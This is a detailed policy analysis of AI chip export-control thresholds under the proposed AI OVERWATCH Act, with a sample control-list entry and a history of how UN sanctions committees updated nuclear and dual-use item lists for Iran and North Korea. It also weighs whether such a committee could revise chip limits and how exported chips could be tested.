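Both classes exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and central processing units (CPUs) that are not "graphics processing units or similar products".

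The date clause is meant to stop chip makers from designing around the limits. A chip maker in 2027 can't sell China a new chip with a TPP just under 21,000, because the much lower limits for covered chips apply to anything launched after the cut-off. Oddly, the clause would also ban outright a chip launched in 2028 with a TPP of 2,500 and a density of 1.7, while officials could still license the H200, which is more than six times as fast.

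Khawam concludes that under this clause "future chips cannot be designed around the rules". That is too strong, because the date clause uses only the processing limits, not the bandwidth limits. Nvidia could launch a chip in 2027 with the same TPP (2,368) and density (2.9) as the H20 and memory more than twice as fast. The chip would be covered because of its memory but not restricted, so officials could license it.

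The bill freezes the definitions of TPP and performance density as they stood in 3A090 on 1 January 2026. This prevents the Bureau from changing the law by changing a formula, but it also preserves the formula's flaws, such as the arguable gap for analogue chips. The bill's definitions section doesn't define DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, and the bill does not refer to the Bureau's own definitions, which took effect two weeks after the freeze date, on 15 January 2026. If a chip's links carry 500 gigabytes a second each way and its ordinary server connection adds 128, its interconnect bandwidth could be 500, 1,000 or 1,128, depending on what officials count. Only the last figure exceeds the limit of 1,100.

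One part of the definition can change, because the covered class includes whatever the Bureau classifies under 3A090. On a plain reading, the Bureau could widen the class immediately by adding chips to 3A090. It could not narrow the class by removing chips from 3A090, because the numbers in the bill would still apply.

The Bureau may not change those numbers until 24 months after the government sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, but officials must refuse every licence for a covered chip until 14 days after the government submits it, which gives the government a reason to hurry. If the strategy took three months, the numbers could not change for 27 months after enactment. In that time, chip speeds would double at Epoch AI's rate of growth and nearly triple at the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

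After the wait, a change can be made only if it would not harm national security. The Commerce Department must consult the two responsible committees of Congress and send them an updated strategy at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, on which Commerce sits with other departments, must also approve the change by majority vote, so Commerce alone could not relax a limit. The same wait applies to changes that tighten the limits. If a chip designed to get around them appeared a month after enactment, officials would have to use the equivalence clause or add the chip to 3A090.

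### Where the bill stands

Congress had not passed the final defence authorization act for 2027 by early December 2026, so its chip provisions are still unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, and that a Senate vote to allow debate failed on 14 July. Representative Brian Mast had offered the House nearly the same chip text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with a provision letting Congress block individual sales by joint resolution.

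*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a 14 July announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office, says that the Senate's defence package includes the bill, with an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that the office reposted the next day, explains that the ban was shortened from two years. If the Senate kept the 24-month wait in the revision clause, the ban would end before anyone could revise the numbers that define it.

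In November, the House Speaker saw a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to act.

### Two other revision clauses

The European Union's AI Act has a lighter procedure for changing its training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given by the European Parliament and the Council of member governments. It consults national experts first. The change then takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within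 three months, a period either can extend by another three.

The EU procedure has no two-year wait, and a change doesn't need a majority in favour. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as equally risky, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception, so a badly set threshold does less damage. But "state of the art" is an awkward standard for a fixed danger. Under that standard, growth in leading models is a reason to raise the threshold, even though better algorithms have made the same danger reachable with less computing.

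The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would leave adjustments to its international technical body. That body would be well placed to notice when a limit had become too loose, since its inspectors would see how developers train models. Its main task would be to lower the limits. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers would need about 1.7 times less of it by the end of a six-month decision.

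Technical staff can measure that decline, but not how much risk governments should accept. Disagreement about risk is the main reason proposed limits on training differ a thousandfold. A drafter could therefore have governments agree on which AI capability to keep out of reach, and have the technical body periodically convert it into a number of training operations.

### A sample entry

The following entry borrows from all these texts. It covers any chip, or set of chips on one board, with a TPP of 1,000 or more that also meets at least one of these conditions:

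- **a.** a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- **b.** a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more;
- **c.** memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, or memory and interconnect bandwidth of 1,700 or more together.

Exporters rate the chip in its best number format without skipping zeros, and they count any part the maker has disabled only in software. Memory bandwidth means DRAM bandwidth, plus SRAM bandwidth if the chip has more than 200 megabytes of SRAM that programs address directly. Exporters measure interconnect bandwidth at the edge of the package and add both directions.

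The entry excludes graphics cards that have display outputs and a TPP below 6,000 but no HBM or direct links between cards. The TPP ceiling rises by 36% a year to keep ordinary gaming cards off the list. The governments that agreed the entry review the other numbers every year, and the old numbers stay in force until the governments agree on new ones. Between reviews, a technical panel may add a product by name for up to a year if it does a listed chip's job about as well.

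The entry leaves out the American limit that combines a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6. CPUs with matrix units can exceed that limit, and an AI chip in the same range usually has fast enough memory to meet condition c.

### Five products under the sample entry

The CPU in the table is the hypothetical 60-core one, running at boost speed with twelve memory channels and 128 connection lanes. The SRAM chip is Groq's first product, which the company rates at up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Bandwidths are in gigabytes a second.

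| Product | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Memory plus interconnect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 4,378 | Listed under a, b and c |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 5,028 | Listed under c |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 1,072 | Meets a and b, but excluded |
| Server CPU | 2,880 | 1.9 | 614 | 1,638 | Not listed |
| Groq SRAM chip | 6,000 | 8.3 | 80,000 (SRAM) | Over 80,000 | Listed under a, b and c |

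The AI OVERWATCH Act would cover the same three products and leave out the same two. But its bandwidth limits have no minimum TPP, so on a plain reading it would also cover fast network switches, which the sample entry leaves out.

The server CPU is only 62 gigabytes a second below the combined limit. Newer memory modules, at about 70 gigabytes a second per channel, would raise its total to about 1,870. The entry would then cover it, although the upgrade barely changes its value for AI. Dropping the combined limit would solve this, but a maker could then keep a chip's own memory under 1,400 and have the chip read the rest over a link. Excluding CPUs by name, as the American bill does, leaves officials to decide which chips are "similar" to graphics processors.

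The exclusion for gaming cards is generous, because three RTX 4090s have the same TPP as one H100 and the entry doesn't stop a buyer from collecting thousands of them. It would also widen as the ceiling rises to about 15,100 after three years, when a gaming card nearly as fast as an H100 at arithmetic would need no licence. Holding the ceiling at 6,000 would bring ordinary gaming cards onto the list as they improve.

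The entry also misses some data-centre chips. Nvidia's L20 is just under the density limit in condition b, and its ordinary graphics memory is far too slow for condition c. The L2 is dense enough for condition b, but its TPP of 1,544 is below the 1,600 that the condition also requires, and its memory is also too slow for condition c. Both chips are weak, but a buyer can use them in large numbers.

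SRAM chips are a more serious gap. Groq's first chip is listed, but it has far more arithmetic capacity than it needs to serve one user. A maker could reduce a similar chip's TPP to 999, which is below the entry's minimum. Several hundred of these chips running a 70-gigabyte model could still generate up to about 890 tokens a second for one user, more than fifteen times the H20's limit. Lowering the minimum TPP would cover them, but it would also cover more CPUs and perhaps some network equipment.

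The panel's power to add products by name is meant for cases like this one. It could list the TPP-999 chip within weeks of its launch, whereas American officials took about seventeen months to restrict the H20. The maker could still sell chips before the listing, and buyers would face the risk that a legal chip became controlled between order and delivery. The entry could reduce that risk by letting sellers complete orders already paid for, but a well-informed buyer would then place a very large order on the first day.

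## How Security Council committees have updated item lists

The Security Council already keeps binding lists of technical goods, but only for Iran and North Korea. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms transfers, found that UN embargoes on both countries covered some dual-use goods in 2017. The only other multilateral embargoes that did so were the EU's, on the same two countries and Russia.

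The Security Council leaves most of the work of updating item lists to sanctions committees. Each committee consists of all fifteen Council members, administers one sanctions regime and decides by consensus. The 1718 Committee for North Korea and the 1737 Committee for Iran are named after the resolutions that created them in 2006. Both have updated their lists by adopting newer editions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists and by writing their own items. They adopted the newer editions between four months and nearly three years after publication, and usually finished writing their own items within five weeks of the Council's order.

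### From the suppliers' experts to the Council

A change to the nuclear lists goes through four steps:

1. Government experts in the Nuclear Suppliers Group propose a change, such as a new threshold or a clearer unit.
2. The Group's members agree to it by consensus.
3. The Group sends the new text to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes it as a revision of its information circular 254, or INFCIRC/254. Part 1 covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, and Part 2 covers dual-use goods. The IAEA circulates the text without voting on it.
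4. The Security Council or one of its committees decides that the new revision replaces the old one.

After the second step, the Group's members start changing their own export laws. Governments outside the Group do not have to apply the change until the fourth step, and then only towards the sanctioned country. The missile lists come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, another group of supplier states, by a similar route, except that the Council circulates the text under its own document numbers, such as S/2012/947.

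Centrifuge experts do their work in the first step. In the fourth, diplomats in New York decide only whether to accept a finished document. They rarely have reason to reopen a threshold, but any one of them can hold up the whole text.

### Fixed and moving references

A legal text can refer to an outside list through a fixed or a moving reference. A fixed reference is to one edition, so later changes to the list have no effect until somebody amends the reference. A moving reference is to whichever version is current, so changes apply automatically.

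The Council has cited fixed editions of the nuclear lists. The United Nations' *Security Council 1737 Committee Updates the Lists of Items* (2013) announces that on 4 March 2013 the Iran committee replaced INFCIRC/254/Rev.9/Part 1 and Rev.7/Part 2 with Rev.11/Part 1 and Rev.8/Part 2. The committee skipped Rev.10/Part 1, so that edition never applied to Iran.

A moving reference would have spared the committee these decisions, but it would also have let the Group change a binding UN measure without the approval of the Council, whose members in 2013 included Pakistan, a country outside the Group. If the Group had dropped an item because it had become too common to control, the UN ban on selling it to Iran would have lapsed the same day.

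Fixed references can also introduce errors. In 2012, the Iran committee's web page, archived as the United Nations' *Selected Documents Related to the Work of the Security Council Committee*, listed the two nuclear texts correctly, but further down it swapped their revision numbers, giving the successors of the original 2006 list as Rev.7/Part 1 and Rev.9/Part 2. An exporter who followed the incorrect entry would have looked for an edition of the dual-use list that the IAEA had not yet published.

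The European Union has used both methods for North Korea. Its regulation (European Union, 2017) bans any other item on the conventional-arms list "adopted by the Sanctions Committee", without naming an edition. The regulation's annex, *Goods and technology referred to in points (a) and (c)* (European Union, 2019), copies out several UN lists in full, and those copies do not change until the EU amends them. The annex also bans everything on the EU's general dual-use list, which includes the Group's items and which the EU updates regularly. EU exporters can therefore be using a newer nuclear list than the one the Council has adopted. An out-of-date UN list matters most in countries that have no good list of their own.

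### How long the nuclear updates took

The table gives the time between the date on each IAEA text and its adoption at the UN.

| Decision | Text adopted | Date of the text | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Iran, June 2010 | Rev.9/Part 1 | 7 November 2007 | 31 months |
| Council on Iran, June 2010 | Rev.7/Part 2 | 20 March 2006 | 51 months |
| Iran committee, 4 March 2013 | Rev.11/Part 1 | 12 November 2012 | 4 months |
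| Iran committee, 4 March 2013 | Rev.8/Part 2 | 30 June 2010 | 32 months |
| North Korea committee, April 2014 | Rev.12/Part 1, Rev.9/Part 2 | November 2013 | 5 months |
| Council on Iran, 1 August 2017 | Rev.13/Part 1, Rev.10/Part 2 | 8 November 2016 | 9 months |
| North Korea committee, about October 2017 | Rev.13/Part 1, Rev.10/Part 2 | 8 November 2016 | About 12 months |

The last date is an estimate. The United Nations' *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export*, a table of the North Korea lists, cites document S/2017/908 for this change, and the document's number places it around the end of October 2017.

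The Iran list was the slowest to be updated. On 9 June 2010, Resolution 1929 set the dual-use list at Rev.7, which dated from 2006. The IAEA's Rev.8 is dated three weeks later, but the Iran regime kept Rev.7 until March 2013, when it was almost seven years old. The Council had already applied Rev.8, along with Rev.11/Part 1, to North Korea in January 2013, so for six weeks it applied different editions of the same lists to the two countries.

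The 2014 update to the North Korea lists was faster, probably because the committee had a deadline. In resolution 2094 of March 2013, the Council told the committee to update the nuclear and missile lists within twelve months and annually after that. If the committee failed, the Council would do it within another thirty days. Security Council Report's *S/2014/253*, a short entry by an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the result as the update the resolution had requested. The chair's letter is dated 8 April 2014, a month after the deadline.

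The committee missed no nuclear revision between 2014 and late 2016, since the Group's next texts were Rev.13 and Rev.10. It has since fallen behind. The Group had amended its dual-use list again by 2019 and has published a newer one since, but the UN's table still has the November 2016 texts.

The Council itself updated the Iran list in 2017. By then, Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, had ended the earlier Iran resolutions and their committee. The United Nations' *Security Council Updates Lists of Items Referred to in Paragraph 2* (2017) describes the list as goods whose sale to Iran needed the Council's advance approval, case by case. It had become a licensing list, much like those that national governments keep.

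### Items that a committee chose itself

The North Korea committee also wrote entries of its own, usually after a nuclear or missile test. It wrote its first on 16 July 2009, 34 days after the Council had told it to strengthen the sanctions. According to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 16 July 2009 from the Acting Chairman* (2009), the committee banned graphite "designed or specified for use" in electrical discharge machines, which cut metal with sparks, and para-aramid fibre such as Kevlar. Neither entry contained a number. The committee promised to work quickly on more items, but two years later the UN Panel of Experts (2011), the investigators who assisted the committee, was still recommending a longer list.

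In 2016 the Council set a deadline. Resolution 2270 of 2 March gave the committee fifteen days to name more goods, and the committee approved a list on 29 March, twelve days late. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 4 April 2016 from the Chair* (2016) contains that list, and several of its entries are broader than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's:

- **Maraging steel:** the committee's threshold is 1,500 megapascals, for bars and tubes at least 75 millimetres across. The Group's is 1,950.
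- **Frequency changers:** the committee covers any multiphase model that can supply 40 watts at some point between 600 and 2,000 hertz. It left out the Group's condition on frequency control, so a model with 0.3% control, which the Group's entry misses, is on the committee's list.

Other entries give only a name, such as "Laser welding equipment" and "Plasma cutting equipment". The entry for flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes, refers to INFCIRC/254/Rev.9/Part 2. When the committee later updated the nuclear list to Rev.10, the 2016 entry did not change.

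A committee can accept entries this broad when they apply to a single country that buys little. The same entries in a worldwide licensing system would cover a large part of ordinary manufacturing. The letter says the list sets no precedent for other export control regimes, so committee members evidently saw this risk.

The Council then asked for a different kind of list, covering dual-use goods for conventional weapons. The UN Security Council's *S/RES/2321 (2016)* bound all states to the list before it existed and gave the committee fifteen days to adopt it. The committee did so on the last day, 15 December 2016. According to NK News' *In full* (2017), the Chinese government turned the list into national rules 41 days later, on 25 January 2017.

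The committee produced four more lists in 2017, each 17 to 31 days after the Council resolution that ordered it, adopted on either 5 August or 11 September. One of the lists included particle accelerators, flash X-ray machines, seismic detectors and software for calculating how neutrons behave (Lederer, 2017, *UN adds 32 items to list of prohibited goods for North Korea*).

### Who wrote the lists, and how members approved them

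The committee could work this quickly because others had already done most of the technical work. The summary of the United States' *Letter dated 11 September 2017 from the Permanent Representative* (2017) describes an "expansion proposal" for conventional-arms dual-use goods. American diplomats sent the letter on the day the Council ordered the list, and the committee approved a 48-page document three weeks later.

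Much of the wording in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 2 October 2017 from the Chair* (2017) comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list, and signs of the copying remain. Under one note, unfinished chips are judged "against the parameters of 3.A.1.a", and an entry on engine parts refers to "9.E.3.c". Both are Wassenaar codes that match no entry in the UN document. Four lines on frequency converters appear twice, and the numbering of the aerospace items jumps from 10 to 12. Many terms are in quotation marks, as in the Wassenaar list, but the UN document omits most of the definitions.

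The committee's own experts did more investigating than drafting. In 2016 the panel had eight members, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 December 2016 from the Chair* (2016). Their listed fields included missiles, nuclear issues, customs, finance and shipping, but not computing hardware.

Committee members approve most decisions in writing, through a no-objection procedure. The chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, usually a few working days away, and the proposal passes if nobody objects. In 2016 the committee held four informal meetings, none on the days it adopted its two item lists, so it almost certainly approved both lists this way.

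Silence counts as agreement, so easy decisions are quick. But a single member can object, or place a hold if it wants more time. In December 2014 the committee limited holds to nine months, according to Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events* (2020). That is longer than the time between the IAEA's text and the UN's adoption of it, both for Part 1 in the 2013 case and for the 2014 update.

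Any of the fifteen members can block a proposal in a Security Council committee, whereas only the five permanent members can do so alone in the Council itself. To limit the effect of such blocking, the Council's orders to committees in 2009, 2013 and 2016 provided that the Council would finish the work if the committee failed to act in time. An elected member then gains little by blocking a list, though a permanent member can still use its veto in the Council.

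The fallback seems to explain much of the speed, but the timing also mattered. Unlike a routine revision, this work came just after a weapons test had led the Council to agree on sanctions, and every government on the committee had taken part in that vote.

### Chips and computers on the 2017 lists

In the electronics section of the list of 2 October 2017, the fifth item under general-purpose integrated circuits is "Neural network integrated circuits". The entry has no threshold, technical note or exclusion, so on a plain reading it could cover a phone processor with a small neural network unit as well as a data-centre chip. It is debatable whether it covers graphics processors, which companies sell for several purposes.

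Other electronics entries do have numbers:

| Item | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Programmable logic chips | More than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, or a one-way peak serial data rate of 500 gigabits a second or more |
| Custom chips whose function or intended equipment is unknown | More than 1,500 terminals, a typical gate delay under 0.02 nanoseconds, or an operating frequency above 3 gigahertz |
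| Radiation-hardened chips | A total dose of 5 × 10³ gray or more, or either of two other radiation limits |
| Optical and X-ray lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers | A light source below 193 nanometres, or a smallest feature of 45 nanometres or less |

None of these measures how fast a chip does arithmetic. The lithography entry is the most similar to the American chip rules, which use parameters and formulas. It defines the smallest feature as the wavelength times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The best machines that use 193-nanometre light have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 50 nanometres, so the entry does not cover them. Chip makers nevertheless use these machines to make much finer circuits by printing a layer in several passes.

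The October list has no section on computers, but the list of 5 September 2017 does, and the EU copied it into Part VII of its annex. *Council Regulation (EU) 2017/1548* (Council of the European Union, 2017) cites the resolution's paragraph as the source of Part VII, but describes the goods as related to weapons of mass destruction, whereas the UN calls them conventional-arms items. The computer entry covers computers specially designed to withstand radiation beyond any of three limits: a total dose of 5 × 10³ gray, a dose rate of 5 × 10⁶ gray a second, or an error rate of 1 × 10⁻⁸ per bit per day. It has no limit on speed, although the Wassenaar states had one for computers at the time.

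The copied texts soon went out of date. The October list refers to materials "for use as absorbers of electromagnetic waves", a phrase the Wassenaar states replaced in their own list on 7 December 2017 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Summary of Changes*, 2017). The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 December 2018 from the Chair* (2018), the committee's report for 2018, mentions new designations of ships and guidance on humanitarian aid but no change to an item list.

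By then the electronics thresholds mattered much less, because in December 2017 the Council banned all sales to North Korea of goods under chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs codes, which include computers and integrated circuits. The ban covers all chips, so nobody needs to measure a chip's speed to enforce it. A ban this wide suits a near-total embargo on one country, but even then the Council had to provide for exemptions, which the committee grants case by case.

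### Where the lists stand in late 2026

The North Korea committee can still specify more goods, but it no longer has investigators. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of its Panel of Experts, whose mandate ended on 30 April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, which can publish findings but has no standing in the committee.

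The nuclear lists for North Korea are still Rev.13/Part 1 and Rev.10/Part 2, which are both ten years old. The committee also has the lists it wrote between 2009 and 2017. Updating any of them would require the consent of Russia, which ended the panel. A broader clause fills some of the gaps by requiring governments to block any item, except food or medicine, that they judge could directly help North Korea's armed forces.

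For Iran, governments disagree about whether any UN list applies. Resolution 2231 set time limits on its nuclear trade rules, as a report by the UN Secretary-General explains, and included a mechanism for restoring the older resolutions. On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the Council that Iran was seriously breaching the nuclear deal. The older resolutions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The vote failed, and the UN Secretariat has treated the sanctions as back in force since 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China call the move invalid and say that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The Council does not appear to have settled the dispute.

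If the European governments are right, the old resolutions return as they stood before resolution 2231, and their fixed references point to older editions of the nuclear lists. The Council's update of August 2017 would no longer count. The Iran committee's last known change to those lists was in March 2013, so the texts in force would be Rev.11/Part 1, from 2012, and Rev.8/Part 2, from June 2010. The dual-use list for Iran would then be six years older than the one for North Korea, and older than the one that applied to Iran before the sanctions returned. If Russia and China are right, Iran is under no UN item list at all. Either way, a new edition for Iran would need a decision from a committee that these two permanent members say has no legal basis.

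## Whether a committee could revise AI chip limits the same way

The case for giving AI chip limits to a Security Council committee is an argument from the nuclear lists. Fifteen diplomats kept those lists roughly current for several years without knowing much about centrifuges, so a similar committee might do the same for processors. The argument needs five premises:

1. An expert body outside the Council already produces numbers that governments agree on.
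2. Those numbers need changing rarely enough for a committee that decides by consensus.
3. The committee's members want the list to achieve the same thing.
4. Governments can check a product against the numbers.
5. The Council may lawfully leave this kind of rule-making to a committee.

All five premises were true or nearly true for North Korea in 2013. For AI chips, governments can mostly check the numbers and the Council can delegate within limits, but the other three premises are doubtful.

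### Who would supply the numbers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the obvious candidate. Its dual-use list already has a speed limit for computers, and the North Korea committee borrowed heavily from that list in 2017. The arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Russia. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips.

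Wassenaar members decide by consensus, and SIPRI reports that a Russian veto kept them from agreeing on several new entries to the list. They can still make small changes. In 2025 they adjusted thresholds for lasers and rechargeable batteries and dropped some underwater cameras and lights that no longer have military significance. The chair's summary of that year's changes doesn't mention AI chips. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, described American and European talks about a "Wassenaar minus one" that would leave Russia out. It also cited a think tank's complaint that the members need unanimity and hold only one plenary meeting a year.

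The other supplier groups are not working much better. According to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the Nuclear Suppliers Group deadlocked over its chair for 2026 before settling on Argentina. The Missile Technology Control Regime could not agree on a chair, and held no plenary in 2025.

Governments that agree with one another have adopted controls despite the blockage. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom each adopted their own. EU law also lets one member state require licences for items on another's national list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). In June 2025 the member states agreed to make the blocked controls uniform, and in September the European Commission put them on the EU-wide list.

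The next annual update covered AI hardware. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it adds some advanced computing chips, including chips with one or more "digital processing units", the phrase American officials use in 3A090. The addition presumably comes from the extra commitments that EU states have made, since the Wassenaar chair listed nothing like it. It took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by AEB, which sells export-control software.

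So a committee would have an American entry and a European one to start from, though they may not match. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, American, EU and British rules in the earlier round of controls were converging but did not have identical scope.

Russia and China had no part in writing these texts, but governments will accept a list they didn't help write if it restricts another country. China doesn't belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, yet it voted in 2006 to apply that group's list to North Korea. Pakistan, which is outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, sat on the Iran committee that adopted the Group's newer texts in 2013. A worldwide chip list, however, would also restrict the governments that accept it.

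The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members, who include Chinese and Russian experts, serve in a personal capacity. Its job is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its remit excludes military uses. The panel could help a committee by reporting how fast chips improve, or how much computing a given ability now takes. But it has no mandate to recommend a threshold, and an annual report would be slow for this purpose. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

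### How much would change during the wait

The committees for Iran and North Korea took between four months and nearly three years to adopt a new nuclear text. The table applies those delays to chips, using the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's top chips and the estimate that the computing needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year.

| Time to adopt a revision | Speed of the top chip | Memory bandwidth of the top chip | Computing needed to train a given model |
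|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 69% of the old figure |
| 12 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 33% |
| 32 months | 4.1 times | 2.0 times | 5% |

A limit on training runs would stop working if it went as long without revision as the North Korea lists, which are now ten years old. At the same rate, a training limit of that age would be about 59,000 times too high. The exact figure is unreliable, but the limit would be far too high at any plausible rate.

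Limits on total processing performance (TPP) work better than the table suggests, because a faster top chip is still over the limit. Problems start only when ordinary products exceed it too. The gap between the limit and the nearest ordinary product therefore matters more than the growth rate, and by that measure the slowest-growing parameter is among the first to need attention. One new generation of memory modules would put an ordinary server processor over the sample entry's combined limit for memory and links, but leave it well under the limit for memory alone.

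Definitions need revising least often. The present TPP formula dates from October 2023 and has not needed revision since, although Nvidia has released two new chip families. The Wassenaar states have raised their computer limit several times since 2005 without changing its unit. This suggests having governments agree on the formulas by consensus every few years and update the numerical limits through a faster procedure.

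Washington has also been slow, and a committee acting within a year would have restricted the H20 sooner than American officials did. But a committee can start only after the outside experts have finished. Suppose a maker launches a chip designed around the limits in January. The Wassenaar states meet in December, so even if they agree at once, the committee receives a text eleven months after the launch. Committees have taken four to 32 months to act, so the revision would arrive 15 to 43 months after the launch.

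The North Korea committee wrote its own lists within weeks, but a new Nvidia product would not prompt fifteen governments to act as quickly as a weapons test would. If one of them placed a hold, the chip could stay on sale for another nine months.

### Whether the members want the same thing

American chip rules target China and Russia, two of the Security Council's five permanent members. The January 2026 rule makes exporters name any remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The United States can't expect China and Russia to consent to a common list when it designs its own controls to hold them back.

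The United States also needs the Council less than it did over North Korea. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Washington can pressure the governments of the few countries where these firms operate. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider import restrictions, tighter licensing and blacklisting for countries and companies that help buyers evade the rule. Such pressure causes friction even with allies. When a bill in Congress proposed new restrictions that could affect ASML, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that Europe's own controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid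 to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

At the UN, governments have mostly argued about whether such controls are legitimate. In December 2021 the General Assembly passed a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which objected to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The vote was 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, and the United States and most of its allies voted against. At the Security Council's first general debate on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador accused certain developed countries of obstructing the technological development of others, and Russia's representative asked whether the Council should be discussing AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published that October, opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". In September 2026 the White House science adviser stated the American position that dialogue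 must not drift towards global governance. No government appears to have proposed a chip list in the Council.

These statements don't rule out every kind of list, because a list can have different targets.

A list aimed at one state would be the easiest to pass but would achieve the least. North Korea already can't legally buy any chip, and the Security Council's permanent members disagree about whether any UN list for Iran is in force.

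A list aimed at terrorists and criminals has better prospects, since no permanent member of the Security Council wants them to have powerful AI. The Soviet Union and the United States helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s, during their own arms race, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Rivals can therefore still agree to restrict third parties. But a limit on single chips is poorly suited to stopping small groups, which can rent computing power or run a stolen model on gaming cards. Requiring cloud companies and chip dealers to identify their customers would probably do more.

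Only a list that binds every state, including the permanent members of the UN Security Council, could slow the development of the most capable models, and the United States and China would have to reach a bargain first. Every revision would reopen that bargain, because each threshold favours one side. For example, a worldwide ban on chips with a TPP above 20,000 would cover Nvidia's Rubin but not Huawei's best chip of late 2025. A ban on clusters above a certain total TPP would be more even, but China has fewer chips and would have less to dismantle. By contrast, no member's position in the world depends on the result when the Nuclear Suppliers Group changes the strength threshold for a listed steel.

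Scher and colleagues think a shared fear could make up for this. They designed their draft treaty for governments that have come to see superintelligent AI as a danger to everybody, including themselves. Such governments would disagree less over numbers, but each would still prefer the version that disadvantaged it less. Without that shared fear, better committee procedure would not help much.

### Whether governments can check a chip's numbers

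The United States has already written a test procedure. Under the January 2026 rule, a laboratory must examine every shipment of H200-class chips before it leaves for China, though the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose a representative sample. The laboratory must confirm that four properties are no higher than the exporter declared: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory inside the package. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, own no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from the sale except its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

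Sampling works well against crude cheating. If a tenth of the chips in a shipment are faster than declared, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one in a hundred is faster, the chance falls to 26%, but then the seller has smuggled very little. Aarne and Petrie use the same formula in a proposal for chips with built-in compliance mechanisms. Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised devices. They also propose sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities, so that a maker could not steer compromised chips to a friendly facility.

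Firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and sets limits such as how fast it runs and which parts are switched on, is harder to deal with. A maker can ship a fast chip with firmware that slows it enough to pass the test, then let the buyer install a faster version a month later. A maker can also remove a limit by accident, as Nvidia did in 2021 when it published a driver meant for developers that lifted its own cap on how fast the RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

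The January rule doesn't deal with firmware directly. Exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch or last shipment, which would reveal an openly revised product but not an update sent over the internet. They must also report the chip's peak power consumption, which is useful because a chip built to draw far more power than its declared speed requires may be able to run faster than declared. However, the laboratory isn't required to check that figure.

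An international test could close most of this gap by rating what a chip could do if unlocked, rather than its speed as shipped. The laboratory would establish which parts the maker has permanently disabled, for example by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon, and rate the chip with everything else switched on. The maker would have to provide a list of the blown fuses and the tools its own engineers use to change the firmware. If it refused, the laboratory would rate the chip as though nothing were disabled. An H20 rated that way would get roughly the same rating as an H100, because they share a design, so Nvidia would have a strong reason to cooperate.

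Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's laboratories, but each could test the other's exports, and a third laboratory could settle disputes. Chipmakers might complain that a rival's laboratory would learn their designs, but analysts already buy competitors' chips and cut them open, so a speed test would reveal little more.

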